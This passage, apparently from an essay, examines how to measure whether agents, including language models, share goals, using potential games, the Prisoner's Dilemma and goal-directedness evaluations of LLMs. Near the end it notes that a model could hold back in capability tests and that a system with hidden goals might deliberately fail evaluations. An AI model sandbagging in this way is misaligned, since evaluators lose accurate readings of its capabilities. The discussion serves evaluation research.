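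Their example is a mouse in a corridor, with cheese either to its left or to its right. If we predict the mouse's move by tossing a coin, we give its actual move a probability of ½, and the natural logarithm of ½ is −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and we assume that it wants cheese but makes mistakes 20% of the time, the average logarithm of the probability we give to its actual move is −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because the method allows for different levels of competence, a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes can still have a goal.

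We can test this definition with a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma below is also a potential game, a type that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described in 1996:

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | 3 each | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| **Total payoff** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Potential** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If Eve cooperates, Adam raises his payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and the potential rises by the same amount, from 0 to 2. If Eve defects, he raises his payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, and the potential rises from 2 to 3. Whatever Eve does, we can predict Adam's choice perfectly by assuming that he wants to maximise the potential, and we can predict Eve's choice in the same way. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, both score 0.69 for maximising the potential, the highest possible score with two actions.

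Under a purely behavioural test, Adam and Eve would therefore count as having a shared goal, which they fully achieve by both defecting. But they have opposite preferences about who should be the lone defector, and both would be better off if they both cooperated. We could predict their choices equally well by assuming that each wants a high payoff for themselves, so we can't tell from their behaviour in this game which description is right.

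The measure also gives Adam 0.69 for the goal of a high total payoff, although he lowers the total every time he defects. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can score as highly for minimising a function as for maximising it, because neither is likely to happen by chance. They suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This would remove the total payoff from Adam's possible goals but keep the potential.

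In some potential games, the players do want the same thing. *Stochastic Potential Games* (2020) lists the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example alongside team games and games in which the players have identical rewards. In *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, Sandholm (2009) splits a game into parts, each with its own set of *active* players, whose choices affect the payoffs in that part. A game is a potential game if and only if the active players in every part have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs.

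In the part of this Prisoner's Dilemma where only Adam is active, he gains 1.5 on average by defecting, and Eve loses 3.5. Adam's gain counts towards the potential, but Eve's loss doesn't, because she isn't active in that part. The potential therefore includes what each player gains by changing their own choice, but not the harm this does to the other player.

For this reason, raising the potential may not benefit the group. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) explains that players who maximise the potential also maximise social welfare if the two rise together. When players have identical payoffs, the potential can be their common payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2 as the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 3.

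We could find out what Adam wants by letting him choose between both players cooperating and both defecting, a choice he doesn't have in the game. He will choose mutual defection if he wants a high potential and mutual cooperation if he wants a high payoff. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might distinguish true goals from spurious ones by changing an agent's situation and seeing which goals still predict its behaviour. A behavioural definition that covered enough hypothetical choices could pass the test, but to apply it we would need to know much more than what the agents did.

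A behavioural test can also make partners with the same goal appear to have different ones. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent could reach its goal by entering any of several squares. It went to the nearest ones, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its real reward did. A second agent with the same reward might start elsewhere and head for different squares. Someone who took the function that best predicted each agent's behaviour to be its goal would conclude that the two agents had different goals.

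Intermediate steps cause a related problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent will appear at least as strongly directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. Suppose two people are clearing the same mountain road, one to bring in trade and the other to bring in an army. A behavioural test would find that both have the goal of clearing the road. They do share that aim for now, but we can infer little from it about whether they will cooperate once the road is open.

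### Is there a fact about what an agent wants?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such problems are more fundamental than a flaw in any one formula. On its account, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular model fits a system, not an objective fact about the system.

One of their arguments concerns how finely we describe a goal. If a mouse runs to some cheese, it may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a large margin. The level of detail matters when we compare agents, because two mice that each want some cheese can both be satisfied if there are two pieces, but not if both want the larger one.

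Another argument uses two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same time. In a cooperative version, both benefit whichever mouse finds it, while in a competitive version, each wants to get there first. MacDermott and colleagues' framework models a single agent with no other decision-makers, but each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard say that to make the problem manageable, we have to assume at the start whether the mice are cooperating or competing. If so, we can't use the result to find out whether they share a goal. Even if both mice run straight to the cheese, we may not be able to tell which version they are in.

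Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for us to recognise it. This is weak evidence against looking inside, because a different classifier, or data on the networks' activity while they ran, might have worked.

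Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a model's activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, to navigate to a goal square on a grid. From its activations, they recovered a rough map showing the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model makes a wrong move that would be right according to its own map, it is probably mistaken about the grid, and we have no reason to think it has a different goal.

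The model's behaviour was sometimes ambiguous. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may have had a second goal of getting keys, or the key may only have distracted it. If two copies collided on the way to the key, they would look like rivals under the first explanation and like clumsy partners under the second.

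Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we have to choose how finely to describe a goal, but this doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Once we specify the possible outcomes, such as which mouse gets which piece, how we word the mice's goals no longer affects whether they rank those outcomes alike, though it may still be very hard to find out whether they do. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing agents in realistic simulations instead, and accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

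### Goals and capability, reported separately

A compromise is to define goals by how agents rank outcomes and to report separately how well the agents pursue those goals. Under this definition, the clones have different goals, and so do Adam and Eve in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two drivers share a goal but lack a common rule. This fits Sourbut and colleagues' result that alignment and capability can vary independently.

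Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, show how to allow for capability when measuring one agent. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the agent's capabilities − random result)

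One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the model can measure only roughly. Suppose a random choice of blocks gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds a tower of only 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. If it reaches 17 cm, it scores 1, even though a perfect measurer could reach 17.5 cm.

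To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, didn't fully use their capabilities. They often took too few measurements to estimate the blocks' heights well. Adding encouragement to the prompt helped only somewhat.

A low score is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the goal. One model that measures each block only once may want a tall tower but not try hard, while another may prefer to finish quickly. Under the compromise, only the second has a different goal, but the formula gives both the same score. A model could also hold back in the separate tests. It would then appear to have low capability and full goal-directedness, even though it wasn't trying at either stage. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with hidden goals might deliberately fail an evaluation if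 failing served those goals.

With several agents, we also have to decide whose capability to measure. Suppose Adam and Eve both choose Low in Hi-Lo and get 1 each. Given Eve's choice, Adam would average ½ by choosing at random and could get at most 1, so he scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' formula, and so does Eve. As a pair, they would average ¾ by choosing at random and could get 2, so they score only (1 − ¾) / (2 − ¾), or 0.2. They have the same goal, and neither could have done better by changing only their own choice. We can see what went wrong only if we report the pair's score as well as each player's.
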